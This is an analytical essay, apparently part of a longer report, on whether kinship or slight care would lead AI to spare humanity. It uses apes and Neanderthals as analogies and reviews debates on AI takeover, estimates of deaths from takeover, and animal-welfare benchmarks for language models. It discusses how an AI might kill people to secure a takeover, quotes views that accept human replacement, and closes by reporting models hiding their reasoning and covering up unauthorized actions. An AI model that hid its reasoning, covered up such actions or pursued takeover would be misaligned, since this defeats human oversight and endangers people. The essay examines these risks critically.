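Humans and chimpanzees have the same sequence in nearly 99% of the DNA that researchers can line up between them. Natural selection does not treat this similarity as relatedness. If it did, it would favour a woman who gave up one child so that a chimpanzee could raise two. A chimpanzee's extra offspring add nothing to the human gene pool, so a human gene for helping chimpanzees does not spread through them, while the help still reduces its carriers' own reproduction.

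### Empathy and evolutionary distance

Animals can't read one another's genomes, so those that favour kin rely on cues such as smell, appearance or having grown up together. These cues can mislead them, as when a small bird feeds a cuckoo chick. Human concern for apes might be a similar side effect of feelings that evolved among people. If so, apes could benefit from it even though Hamilton's rule doesn't predict that people would help them.

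Miralles, Raymond and Lecointre (2019), in *Empathy and compassion toward other species decrease with evolutionary divergence time*, tested whether people feel less empathy and compassion for species more distantly related to humans. They collected four photographs of each of 52 species, including humans, other animals, four plants and a fungus. Each volunteer saw 22 random pairs of photographs online. For each pair, some volunteers chose the organism whose emotions they felt better able to understand, and the others chose the one they would save if both were in danger of death. The analysis covered 2,347 European adults.

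A species' score was the share of its pairings in which people chose it. Empathy scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.91 and compassion scores from 0.08 to 0.79. Both fell with evolutionary distance from humans, then levelled off for species that separated from our line more than about 600 million years ago. Compassion fell more slowly, with some odd exceptions. People were much less willing to save a tick than to save its relatives, and more willing to save an oak than other plants.

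This is good evidence of a gradient in empathy across the whole tree of life, but we can learn little from it about the great apes. For the species closest to us, the fitted empathy curve falls by about 0.12 per 100 million years. Orangutans separated from our line less than 10 million years before chimpanzees did, so the curve predicts a difference of about one percentage point between them, which is too small to matter to a donor or a government. The volunteers also gave up nothing when they saved an animal in a photograph, whereas a farmer who spares an orangutan may lose part of a crop.

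Miralles and colleagues think people respond to likeness rather than to relatedness itself, since closer relatives share more of the features people recognise in each other. *Why Humans Prefer Phylogenetically Closer Species* (Ragusa, 2025), a research review, similarly emphasises faces, eyes, voices and movement, along with pets and children's stories. These preferences can change. People often feel more compassion for octopuses after learning how they solve problems, and for bees after learning how they cooperate. The preferences also don't always match relatedness, since people poison rats and take dogs to the vet even though rats are more closely related to humans.

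*Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which 296 Americans decided who should get the only dose of a life-saving medicine. The participants favoured a human over a chimpanzee even when the chimpanzee had the greater mental capacity. In similar dilemmas with dogs and pigs, children aged five to nine favoured humans much less than adults did, so people probably learn part of this preference from their culture.

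### Relatives as rivals

Close relatives often need the same food and territory, which can make them each other's most serious competitors. Darwin expected the struggle for existence to be most severe between similar forms. In 2011 Cyrille Violle and colleagues tested this idea by growing pairs of single-celled organisms together in bottles. One species eliminated the other more often, and sooner, when the two were closely related. But experiments with plants and algae have found a weak link or none, so relatedness is only a rough guide to competition.

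The history of our relatives fits rivalry better than care. If kinship produced care, our closest relatives should have fared best. But our two closest known relatives disappeared, possibly through competitive exclusion, and the ape that has recovered best is the mountain gorilla, not the more closely related chimpanzee or bonobo. Closeness also exposed chimpanzees to decades of harmful laboratory experiments, because their bodies respond to some human diseases much as ours do.

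Hamilton's rule can even work against a close relative, contrary to the argument that kinship protects. Once *Homo sapiens* and Neanderthals interbred, genes from both groups competed in the same mixed population, where a Neanderthal was less genetically similar to a *Homo sapiens* than the average member was. Relatedness (*r*) between the two is then negative, and selection could in theory favour harming the Neanderthal. Biologists know of few clear examples of this in nature, and any effect on the Neanderthals was probably slight.

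AI systems need land, electricity and minerals, which people also use. A machine whose abilities closely resembled those of humans might be more of a rival than one whose abilities did not, as Bengio and colleagues' comparison with an invasive species implies.

### AI as humanity's descendant

Some AI researchers describe AI as humanity's child rather than its cousin. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined a future in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, his synopsis of a later book, he acknowledges that robots could quickly "displace us from existence". This alarms him less than it alarms many people, because he regards the machines as "ourselves in more potent form". He thinks humans should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

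Moravec hopes humans will first have a comfortable retirement. He writes that just as some children can be persuaded to look after elderly parents, people could create "tame" superintelligences to support them for a while. He says this would take advance planning and diligent maintenance, so even he does not expect it to happen by default.

The economist Robin Hanson takes the family relationship more literally. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he defines "genes" as whatever parts of people code for their behaviour and that of their descendants. On this definition, most human genes have been in culture rather than DNA for at least ten thousand years. Developers are giving AIs human tendencies such as laughter, friendship and respect for law, and Hanson expects those AIs to pass them on to the AIs they build. Since natural selection favours creatures that favour their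 descendants, he considers it "a huge evolutionary mistake" to fight AIs for being strange.

The trouble with this argument is that parental love evolved because children carry copies of the DNA that produces it, and AIs carry none of that DNA. Redefining genes to include culture doesn't make the biological conclusion apply to AIs, because culture can spread without benefiting the people who pass it on.

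Hanson's argument also concerns how people should treat AI, while the protection argument requires AI to care about people. Even in families, most care goes from parents to offspring. Relatedness (*r*) is 0.5 in both directions, but a young animal has its breeding life ahead of it. Feeding a parent too old to breed produces no more offspring, unless that parent helps to raise grandchildren. If AI systems ever copied themselves and competed, Hamilton's logic would favour helping copies of the same system over helping humans.

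The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI by trial, error and reward, also encourages people to welcome their successors. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that succession to AI or to augmented humans is inevitable. He argued that humanity has no unified authority that could decide how to run the world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

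None of these steps concerns how the successors would treat humans, and Sutton said the outcome could be good or bad. He called it "our choice" whether to regard AIs as our offspring, but calling them that would not make them any kinder to humans. Sutton also raised the possibility that humans are like "the Neanderthals that give rise to Homo sapiens". This is incorrect, since *Homo sapiens* descends mainly from a separate African line. Patel replied that Nazis were human too, so counting AIs as part of humanity would not be enough to make people comfortable with giving them power.

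Sutton does not promise that humans will survive. In a *Wall Street Journal* essay, quoted at length in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, the writer asked him whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. Sutton said there was nothing sacred about human DNA, and that if humans really were holding the universe back, "I think it would be OK". The descendants view offers little reassurance, because Moravec and Sutton present it partly as a reason to accept being replaced.

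### Descent, likeness and learning

Much of the appeal of calling AI a relative comes from conflating descent, likeness and learning. AI descends from humans in the sense that people built it, but the same is true of land mines. AI inherits no genes that would guarantee it takes after its makers.

Resembling humans doesn't make an AI care about them either. Miralles and colleagues measured empathy in humans, who have a long history of living among other people. Users may feel that empathy for chatbots that talk like people, but sounding human doesn't give a chatbot the same response to humans.

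Learning is a more promising route. Developers train language models to predict vast amounts of human writing, which contains much kindness and moral argument, so the models could acquire human values from it. But Russell says in *AI: What If We Succeed?* that a system that imitates goal-driven people is likely to acquire goals of its own and pursue them "on their own account" instead of helping people achieve theirs. For example, a model that learned from ambitious people might seek power for itself.

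This inheritance may also be temporary. In the talk abstract *The future of AI*, Sutton predicts that AI will come to learn from experience instead of human data. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that the two have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn from their own experience "rather than from us". If they succeed, future AIs could have much less of the cultural inheritance that Hanson's argument depends on.

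### How language models treat animals

If AI does inherit human values, it may also inherit the way humans treat weaker animals. Jotautaitė and colleagues cite estimates that people slaughter more than 70 billion farm animals and over 100 billion farmed fish a year. They gave 17 language models 1,003 statements that take the use of animals for granted, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. On average, the models classified 86% of the statements as speciesist (discriminating by species) but judged only 34% to be morally wrong. More capable models were not consistently more critical. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 30% of the statements to be morally wrong, compared with 21% for the later Claude Sonnet 4.

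A model's opinions about jackets may not predict what it does when it acts for someone. Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, had ten models book activities for customers who did not mention animal welfare. Each list of activities included at least one that exploited animals, and the researchers wrote that option to match the request most closely. Choosing at random would have avoided the harmful options 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided them 64.7% of the time, and GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 avoided them 19% of the time.

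The low scores partly reflect obedience, because a customer who asks for an authentic Seville spectacle may well want a bullfight. When the models worked for a fictional travel company that said it valued animals, their scores rose by an average of 48 percentage points, and Opus 4.8 reached 94%. The models also generally did better on activities whose effects on animals had received more publicity. They avoided swimming with dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time but camel rides in Morocco only 2% of the time. We would expect this pattern if they had learned current human opinion, including its blind spots.

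In the most recent test, *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026), nine models drove tractors on a simulated farm. When an animal blocked the route, the model could run it over without penalty or swerve, which usually used 2 units of fuel from a tank of about 200. No tractor ever ran out of fuel. The models almost always avoided rocks, which damaged the tractor, so they understood the controls.

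How many animals the models killed depended heavily on the wording of their instructions. When instructed to behave as a moral agent, GPT-5.6 Terra killed 0.4% of the animals it met and still brought in the best harvest, while the much older GPT-4o mini killed 98.8%. When the instructions did not mention morality, every model killed at least 84%. Even with the moral instruction, adding four lines about how the tractor worked raised Claude Sonnet 5's kill rate from 3% to 18%, though irrelevant text of the same length had no such effect. All nine models killed wild animals more often than farm animals, which suggests that some models were protecting the farmer's property.

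The models may have treated the farm as a game despite instructions to act as though it were real, and people run over animals in video games too. But a system that spares weaker creatures only after a reminder is not benevolent by default. The tests also don't seem to measure kindness as a single trait. Of the four models given both the travel and tractor tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the first and worst on the second. GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 are the newest models with results, and companies have since released stronger ones. Developers might be able to train models to show more consistent concern for animals, if the training carried over to new situations.

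An AI could be indifferent to animals without being indifferent to humans. Seven models that Jotautaitė and colleagues tested nearly always chose to save one person from a sinking boat over as many as 100 dogs or pigs, a stronger preference than human adults showed. These models may have learned that humans matter most, or, because humans are also the most capable species, that the most capable beings matter most. The same seven models also had to choose between a human and a chimpanzee who both needed medicine, which helps distinguish these two explanations.

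| Mental capacity | Human participants | Seven language models |
|---|---|---|
| Human's is greater | Favoured the human | Six favoured the human |
| Equal | Favoured the human | None had a preference |
| Chimpanzee's is greater | Favoured the human | Five favoured the chimpanzee, two had no preference |

Most of the models seem to have weighed mental capacity rather than species. An AI that applied the same rule to itself and to people would put people second. The evidence is tentative because the models date from 2024 and 2025, and because the descriptions drew attention to mental capacity. The models might have followed any other feature the researchers emphasised. Still, the human participants would be no better an example for an AI to follow. They ignored capacity and favoured their own species, and an AI's own kind would be other AIs.

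## Whether a very small amount of care would be enough

Humans have not become much more generous to apes as they have grown richer, and kinship gives AI no reason to care about people. But even a faint concern for humans might be enough for a powerful AI to spare humanity if it had to give up almost nothing to do so. The alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Nate Soares argued about this in 2023. Both wanted to avoid an AI takeover, but Christiano thought Soares was far too confident that everyone would die in one.

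### Christiano's argument

Christiano uses "kindness" to mean caring about whatever weak agents exist. He measures it by the share of its resources an agent would spend helping them get what they want. Someone who tries to give cows what they want is kind in this sense, unlike someone who keeps cows because they look pretty in a field. Soares calls the same thing "pseudokindness" because he thinks the ordinary word has too many other associations.

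The shares in this debate are so small that they are easier to grasp as sums of money, based on world output of about $110 trillion a year.

| Share of resources | Equivalent for humanity | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A millionth | $110 million a year | People spend roughly $130–$270 million a year on great apes |
| A billionth | $110,000 a year | A high estimate of what sparing humans would cost an AI |
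| A trillionth | $110 a year | A low estimate of the same cost |

Christiano's argument has five steps:

1. An AI that had taken over would gain very little by killing everyone, perhaps a billionth to a trillionth more resources.
2. Humans spend more than a millionth of their resources on the wishes of weak agents.
3. Natural selection hardly acts against kindness this cheap, so a mind can easily end up with some.
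4. AI training has its own sources of kindness.
5. So nobody should be nearly certain that an AI would give humans less than a trillionth.

The spending on great apes suggests that he is right about the human share, if conservation counts as serving the animals' wishes. He is also right about selection. If a trait left its carriers with a billionth fewer offspring than their rivals, selection would take nearly 700 million generations to halve their numbers relative to those rivals. Whether a mind has a trace of kindness therefore depends on accidents of how it formed. Christiano thinks messy minds with many separate desires are more likely to include a kind one.

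Developers train AI models to imitate human writing and reward them for behaving kindly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute that Soares leads, expects this to produce something that only resembles kindness. He compares it to ice cream and condoms, which satisfy evolved desires without serving the purposes those desires evolved for. Christiano replies that weaker pressures of the same sort left humans with real kindness, even towards creatures that could never return a favour.

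Yudkowsky also lists about ten contingent facts that made humans kind, such as their need to trade favours and their habit of understanding others through empathy. Christiano thinks a long list supports his view. If each of ten independent factors had a 20% chance of having a counterpart in an AI, the chance of at least one would be 89%. But the factors might not be independent. Soares suspects that people feel empathy because they model other minds with the same machinery they use for their own. An AI built differently could lack that machinery, and might then lack several of the ten factors.

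Another objection is that humans are a single example and may be mistaking their own quirk for something typical. Christiano answers that this would be a fair complaint about art, which people ask about only because they happen to like it. But any species that builds a powerful AI will want to know whether the AI will be kind, so humans did not choose the question to fit themselves. This removes one source of bias, but the sample is still one. That is enough to refute a claim that kindness is practically impossible, but not to determine whether 10% or 90% of minds would be kind.

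Tests on current models give Christiano's view limited support. On the simulated farm described earlier, some models spared nearly all the animals when told to act morally, but none did so without that instruction.

Christiano concedes that evolution shaped humans while they were not very clever, whereas developers keep training AI as it becomes smarter. He expects that kindness would disappear if it were a real handicap in training for long enough. He also thinks an AI takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, and that handing over control would probably be a mistake even if nobody died.

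### The price of sparing humanity

Christiano's figures for what an AI would lose by sparing people come from a comment on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). Soares had argued that a completely indifferent AI would kill everyone. It could burn living things for fuel or take the Sun's energy, and it would have a reason to remove people who might build a rival superintelligence. Christiano thinks the AI's greatest loss from sparing people would be time, since expanding its industry as fast as possible would wreck Earth's climate. He guesses that keeping the planet habitable would delay it by closer to a month than a year.

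A delay matters to an AI with cosmic ambitions because the expansion of the universe permanently carries galaxies out of reach. A spacecraft leaving today could only ever reach places within about 16 billion light years, and that distance shrinks by roughly one light year every year. The reachable volume shrinks three times as fast as the distance in percentage terms, so a year's delay loses about one part in five billion of it, and a month's delay about one part in 60 billion.

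Sunlight is also cheap. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors and considers leaving a gap for Earth. If Earth's radius is *r* and its distance from the Sun is *d*, the planet intercepts this share of the Sun's light:

π*r*² / 4π*d*² = *r*² / 4*d*²

With a radius of 6,400 kilometres and a distance of 150 million, this is about 0.45 billionths.

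Yudkowsky does not find this reassuring. The same share of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is about $77, and Arnault will not send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it. He might spend it on something, but only because he wanted that thing. Similarly, an AI with some motive to spare humans could easily do so if that took only a tiny share of its resources, but the small size of the share would not give an AI that motive.

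A simple inequality combines the two considerations. Suppose that sparing a weaker group costs the stronger party *C* out of total resources *R*, and that the stronger party is willing to give up a share *k* for the group's sake. It spares the group if

*k* > *C*/*R*

Whether a very small amount of care would be enough depends largely on what share of an AI's resources sparing humans would take. If it takes a billionth, an AI willing to give up a millionth would be setting aside a thousand times what was needed.

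But the inequality assumes that the AI's generosity grows with its wealth. An AI might instead value humanity at a fixed amount, say as much as one extra star. If sparing humans meant giving up a whole galaxy, it would take the galaxy, even if it already had a billion others. Similarly, a shopper who slightly likes apples but much prefers peaches spends the whole budget on peaches rather than a small share of it on apples.

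The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt accepts that some AIs might be like this, but he thinks that caring in proportion to wealth is also natural. He suggests that even people who mostly want to maximise the total good probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy.

Spending on orangutans is a rough test of whether human concern stays at a fixed sum or keeps pace with wealth. Its share of world output hardly changed while output roughly doubled, and a fixed sum would have halved as a share. This suggests that concern roughly keeps pace with wealth, though the same figures are evidence against generosity growing with power. However, one doubling of the economy is a very short test compared with the growth from a planet to a billion galaxies.

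### Soares's replies

Soares agrees that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on people in precisely the right way, they would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. But he doubts that the AI would spend those resources in the right way, and he also doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's exact sense.

Soares says he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but he would rather spend it on helping fish develop into creatures that understand friendship. He expects that people who met a young alien civilisation would similarly try to improve it rather than grant its wishes. If so, humans are not an example of the kind of care that Christiano's argument needs.

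Even a share of someone's resources that looks too small to miss can go entirely to something other than granting the fish their wishes, because that still has to compete with its closest alternative. If someone values granting wishes at 10 points per dollar and remaking the fish at 11, every dollar set aside for fish will go to remaking them. An AI with some fondness for humans might likewise prefer to use the same matter and energy for an improved version of them.

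Sincere care can also go wrong. An AI might grant every wish, and only the most careful people would survive their own requests. It might satisfy a baby's preferences without ever letting the baby grow up. Soares compares this to giving great power to teenagers, who might permanently commit themselves to a foolish philosophy.

*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds more cases. An AI might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that vastly outnumber us. Yudkowsky and Soares use these cases to show how many forms slight care could take. They don't predict either one, and they expect the real outcome to be stranger.

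Christiano thinks this makes decent treatment sound much harder than it is. When ordinary people try to help a creature and find that it hates what they are doing, they try something else. They don't need a complete theory of its welfare to learn that it would rather not die. Humans, unlike fish, can also state their wishes clearly. Soares replied that help people reject is less of a danger than a series of changes they accept one at a time, which together lead to an outcome they would never have chosen.

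Soares said this exchange made him somewhat more inclined to think that a misaligned AI might warp existing people instead of killing them, and he thought the argument for this was strong enough to support a probability of at least 1 in 1,000. Christiano seems to have the better case on survival, because "don't kill us" is about the simplest wish people have, and most ways of caring about their wishes would include it. Soares's examples are more convincing about the kind of life that would follow.

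Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where they were debating, raised a different problem. He thinks a concept such as "the preferences of existing weak agents" may stop making sense to a mind as it grows wiser. People once cared about pleasing the gods of the sky and the harvest. Most of their descendants no longer do, because they don't believe in such gods, and they don't feel any less kind for it. A superintelligence might come to see its concern for existing humans in the same way, and prefer to create better beings.

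One reply in the debate was that an AI that began with some kindness would foresee this and avoid changing itself in ways that led to results it found horrifying. That would work if the change came as one visible choice, but it would be less reliable if the change came through small revisions that each looked like an improvement.

### Conservation and its preferences

In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, another page of the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares dispute the assumption that conservation means keeping nature as it is, which underlies the expectation that AI will preserve humans as humans preserve nature. They mainly expect AI to have strange desires that include nothing like a wish to conserve. But they argue that even a humanlike wish to conserve would not be reassuring, because people prefer to save what they find beautiful or interesting. Pandas have passionate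 defenders, while the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog went extinct with little public attention. Many people would gladly eliminate the mosquitoes that carry malaria.

Their most telling example is parasites. The larvae of jewel wasps, botflies and screwworm flies eat their way out of living hosts. With advanced enough technology, most people would change this, perhaps by altering the insects to anaesthetise their victims or lay their eggs in plants. An AI with a similar urge to correct nature might find some human states of mind abhorrent and breed people without loneliness, or without music.

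The wasp example depends on the wasp having victims, since people would alter it for the sake of the animal it is eating. But that makes the comparison more uncomfortable, because humans slaughter farm animals in vast numbers, and an AI that cared a little about every weak creature might decide that humans needed altering too.

An AI's interest in humans would protect them no better than its fondness would. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, also from the supplement, argues that an AI that wanted fascinating minds to study could almost certainly build some it found more fascinating than humans. An AI that valued history might keep only a record of how people's atoms had been arranged.

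The way people treat living animals gives some evidence for both sides. People have bred dogs and cattle for thousands of years to suit human wants, and some flat-faced dogs struggle to breathe as a result. But conservationists don't try to breed gentler chimpanzees, even though wild chimpanzees sometimes kill their neighbours, and parks are usually meant to let apes live as they did before. This is partly because nobody knows how to redesign a wild ape safely, but many people also think it would be wrong. That kind of respect is much closer to what Christiano has in mind.

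Conservation is not quite pseudokindness, because it mostly serves populations and not the wishes of individual animals. The amount spent on apes' own wishes is therefore smaller than the total for conservation. If it were a tenth of the total, it would be 0.1 to 0.25 millionths of world output, which is still at least a hundred times the high estimate of the share of its resources an AI would give up by sparing humans.

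### When an AI cares slightly and people die anyway

Greenblatt worked through the probabilities in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He agrees with Christiano that sparing humans would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's long-run resources. But he describes several ways in which an AI that cares slightly about humans could still let them die.

An AI might be impatient, in which case a very small amount of care would not be enough to make it wait. A patient AI loses one part in 60 billion of its eventual resources by waiting a month, but one that values next year's resources 5% less than this year's loses about 0.4% of their value.

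The AI might also have rivals. Suppose two AIs are racing to expand, each doubling its industry every six months, and one pauses for a month to move people to safety. Its rival will then be about 12% larger, which could decide a war. The pause would make almost no difference to AI society as a whole in the long run, but the AI that paused could lose everything. Christiano thinks conflict between AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Soares disagrees because he expects one AI to gain a decisive lead quickly.

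Killing people might also make a takeover easier, especially for an AI too weak to be sure of winning otherwise. Greenblatt points out that slight care for people would hardly protect them in this case, since the AI would care far more about winning than about the people it killed.

Finally, an AI might never get round to acting on a very small amount of care. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations rarely do a good job of very small priorities that need few resources and are unrelated to their other work. The treatment of apes supports this, since few wild apes have received even the cheap vaccines that could protect them. Even so, he considers this failure unlikely in an AI already managing an enormous industrial expansion.

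He puts the chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive at about 85%, and the chance that such a motive would not be enough at about 20%. That leaves about a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough to save people from industrial expansion. After adding the dangers of the takeover itself and of AIs that want to harm people, he estimates that a takeover would have a 25% chance of causing human extinction. In the other 75% of cases, about 35% of people die, so the expected death toll is about half of humanity.

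The 85% includes kindness by the AI as well as the possibility that some other powerful party would offer it something in exchange for sparing people. In discussion, Greenblatt put the chance that the AI itself would be slightly kind at only about 50%. A trade would save lives just as well, but it would not be evidence for the protection argument.

One reader of Greenblatt's notes accepted most of his framework but put the chance of even slight care at 10–15%, and the chance of care that came from training at about 1%. The reader reasoned, sensibly, that a takeover would mean developers had failed to give the AI the values they wanted, so it would be surprising if they had succeeded with the one that keeps people alive. Replacing Greenblatt's 85% chance of slight care with 12% lowers the chance that a small motive exists and is enough from about 70% to about 10%. Greenblatt's estimate therefore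 depends mostly on a number for which there is hardly any direct evidence.

People could also survive a takeover but lose a great deal. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* considers it likely that AIs with a slight regard for human welfare would let people live well on modest resources but permanently exclude them from power. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* (2025) expects that even if superintelligence is somewhat nice, most biological humans will die, or die out, 10 to 80 years later. People would not control what happened to them in either future, so slight care could at best give them a life like that of a gorilla in a well-run park.

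### What slight care has bought the apes

People do care about apes, yet most ape populations are still shrinking. This is weaker evidence than it looks against Christiano's view that a very small amount of care would be enough, because sparing apes has required a far larger share of human resources than sparing humans would require of the resources of an AI that had already won.

Guarding a mountain gorilla costs very roughly $3,000–$6,000 a year. At that rate, guarding all of the roughly 850,000 great apes would cost $2.6–$5.1 billion a year, or 23 to 46 millionths of world output. People actually spend about 1 to 2.5 millionths. In the inequality, *k* is therefore between a ninth and a forty-sixth of *C*/*R*, so we should expect continued decline.

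The true gap is probably wider, because this leaves out the value of the land. If we guess that a hectare of oil palm makes a few hundred dollars of profit a year, and that forest holds about one orangutan per square kilometre, then the forest each orangutan lives in could make tens of thousands of dollars a year as oil palm, far more than people spend on protecting the orangutan. Mountain gorillas are the exception because tourism earns enough to compete with farming.

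The apes' decline is therefore compatible with Christiano's view. An AI as generous to humans as humans are to apes would set aside at least a thousand times the resources likely needed to spare humanity. But we can't infer from the apes whether an AI would be that generous, or whether it would be free to act on its generosity when people were in its way.

### Poverty, poor coordination or a weak motive

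Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that conservation may lose to other goals only because human technology is limited. A rich and well-organised AI might do much better if the apes' losses are due to poverty or disorganisation, but greater wealth offers less hope if the reason is that people don't care very much about apes.

Poverty explains much of the farmers' behaviour. The people who decide what happens to an ape are often those who would lose the most by sparing it. A farmer who loses part of a harvest to an orangutan may be giving up several per cent of a year's income, even if the loss is trivial for the world as a whole.

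It explains much less about everyone else. If the world shared the cost of guarding every ape in proportion to income, a person earning $50,000 would pay about $1 to $2.50 a year instead of 12 cents. Compensating people for land would raise the cost, but hardly beyond what rich countries could afford.

The difficulty of coordinating is a better excuse for not saving the apes. One person's $2 won't save a forest, and everyone benefits from the apes' survival whether they contribute or not, so each person can reasonably wait for others to pay. But governments exist partly to solve such problems, and they have solved harder ones when voters cared enough. They have not raised a few dollars per person for the apes, which suggests that voters' motive to save them is also weak.

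The clearest evidence that the motive to be kind is weak comes from cases where kindness requires neither money nor cooperation. Gorilla tourists in Bwindi can lower the risk of infecting the animals just by standing farther back, but most of the tourists researchers observed stood too close. Some may not have understood the risk, and gorillas sometimes approach people. But these visitors had paid hundreds of dollars because gorillas fascinated them, and their wish for a closer look often outweighed the animals' safety. Yudkowsky and Soares would predict this kind of conflict between affection and the other desires that come with it.

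The bans on laboratory experiments on apes suggest the opposite, since governments imposed them once scientists could mostly manage without apes. Christiano expects a slightly kind agent to behave this way when kindness requires giving up almost nothing.

A single AI in full control would have no counterpart to the poor farmers and no one to leave the burden of protecting humans to, so only the strength and form of its motive would matter. Several competing AIs could be much like the countries and companies that share the apes' forests today. Each might prefer that humans survived but be unwilling to fall behind the others to save them.

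## How far the record carries over to AI

What happened to our relatives is a guide to AI only if AI would stand to humans as humans stood to them. The protection and displacement arguments both assume this (premise 4), and it is only partly true. AI systems may come to need land and energy that people also need, and they could become far more capable than humans. But Neanderthals and apes had no control over how *Homo sapiens* turned out, whereas people build and train AI systems and own the machines they run on.

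### "Sometimes" and "by default"

*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (Carlsmith, 2024) sets out the conditions under which an AI would rationally try to take over the world. Two readers argued in the comments about whether the Neanderthals' extinction is a warning.

Matthew Barnett began by arguing that a violent takeover would usually leave an AI worse off, even if it didn't share human values. War is wasteful, everyone under threat has a reason to fight back, and an AI that tried and failed might face shutdown. It could instead grow rich legally by selling its labour. Barnett also expects many AIs with different aims, so a future war would more likely pit mixed coalitions of AIs and humans against each other than pit AIs against humans. He thinks the opposing view wrongly implies that the rest of the world would violently disempower him, since almost nobody fully shares his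 values.

Erich Grunewald replied that all of this applied to the Neanderthals too. Violence against them was risky, they had a strong motive to resist, and trade might have avoided those risks. No single human was in charge, and human groups probably often fought each other. The Neanderthals still died out, and he thought this was largely because of what *Homo sapiens* did. He added that AIs might compete with people for resources and might outnumber them, though he called the analogy imperfect and only one reason among several.

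In reply, Barnett granted that a less intelligent population *sometimes* dies out through competition and violence with a more intelligent one. He said he had been arguing only against the stronger claim that this happens *by default* because the more intelligent population develops goals that lead to the other's extinction unless the two share values.

Barnett is right that the Neanderthals can't establish a default. The seven living species of great ape are evidence against extinction by default, at least over a few centuries, but not against losing control by default, which is closer to what many people who make the strong claim have in mind. For instance, *Simplify EA pitches to holy shit x risk* calls it plausible that "the default fate of a less intelligent species is that of gorillas", which are not extinct.

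But Grunewald's reply shows that Barnett's original argument is incomplete. It explains why AIs might avoid a war, but not why humans would do well in peace. In the earlier example of two groups hunting in one valley, the Neanderthals dwindled by half a per cent a year without anyone attacking them, so the other group's reasons to avoid violence would not have protected them.

The "sometimes" claim may also be enough to justify worry about AI. Barnett agrees that AI is risky but thinks this weaker claim implies fewer concrete policies. Whether it does depends on how likely the bad outcome is. Cities have fire codes even though few buildings burn down, and a 10% chance of everyone dying would justify much stricter precautions than a fire code.

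### Neanderthals brought back to life

Seven months earlier, Barnett had used Neanderthals to make a more hopeful point in *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?* (2023). He imagines that people revive the Neanderthals, engineer them to be smarter and stronger than us, and integrate them into society. Their numbers grow until they could defeat everyone else if they united. Barnett doubts that they would wipe us out, at least in the near to medium term, even if their values differed substantially from ours. He thinks anyone who predicted otherwise would need to explain specifically how it would happen, and that the same goes for AI.

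Ryan Greenblatt replied that the comment Barnett was answering was about taking over the world, not extinction. Greenblatt considers extinction unlikely even after a takeover. He would be basically fine with Neanderthals in charge. In the same discussion, he guessed that a universe run by aliens would be worth 50–90% as much as one under human control, but one run by AIs that had seized power only 10–30%. Barnett suspects that such gaps come from a bias towards evolved or biological beings.

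The thought experiment is a good answer to anyone who argues from capability alone, because being able to kill people is different from having a reason to. It is less helpful on what AIs would want. Revived Neanderthals would presumably grow up in families, feel pain and grief, and form friendships with the people around them. Barnett also stipulates that they have joined our society, and much of the disagreement about AI is over whether it could do so on good terms. Integration sometimes fails even among humans, who, as Barnett points out elsewhere, have committed genocide against other humans over arbitrary characteristics.

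### Three ways to exterminate a species

Four AI researchers at universities and Google, including Richards and Agüera y Arcas, rejected the comparison with extinct species in a 2023 article in the magazine *Noema*. They argued that superior intelligence does not decide which species survive. For example, the spread of land plants in the Late Devonian period, more than 350 million years ago, changed the atmosphere and is thought to have contributed to a mass extinction. About three-quarters of all species died out, many of them surely more intelligent than plants.

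When one species does exterminate another, they wrote, it does so by competing for resources, hunting, or changing the climate or habitat. They argued that AI was doing none of these. It could not physically hunt people, and the emissions from training and running it were tiny compared with those of construction or transport. It was not competing for resources, because people supplied its electricity, chips and buildings. They thought a superintelligence would recognise this dependence and protect humanity, much as humans have reason to protect the plants that make their oxygen. It might find people superfluous only after machines had taken over the whole supply chain, including mining, shipping, chip factories, power plants and cable-laying. Each step towards that point would give people a chance to intervene.

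Most of AI's physical dependence on people remains at the end of 2026. People still run the mines, staff the chip factories, and build and repair the data centres. Data centres use less than 2% of the world's electricity, and when they compete with households for it, human companies and officials make the decisions. Software depends on willing humans a little less than it did. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a research prototype of a virus that uses AI models to break into computers and then runs the models on the captured hardware, though people had to make that hardware and can unplug it.

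The chances to intervene are less secure than they looked in 2023, because people must first notice a problem. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says Anthropic's researchers increasingly worry about models doing more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes problems harder to catch. He also says that Claude and other systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions.

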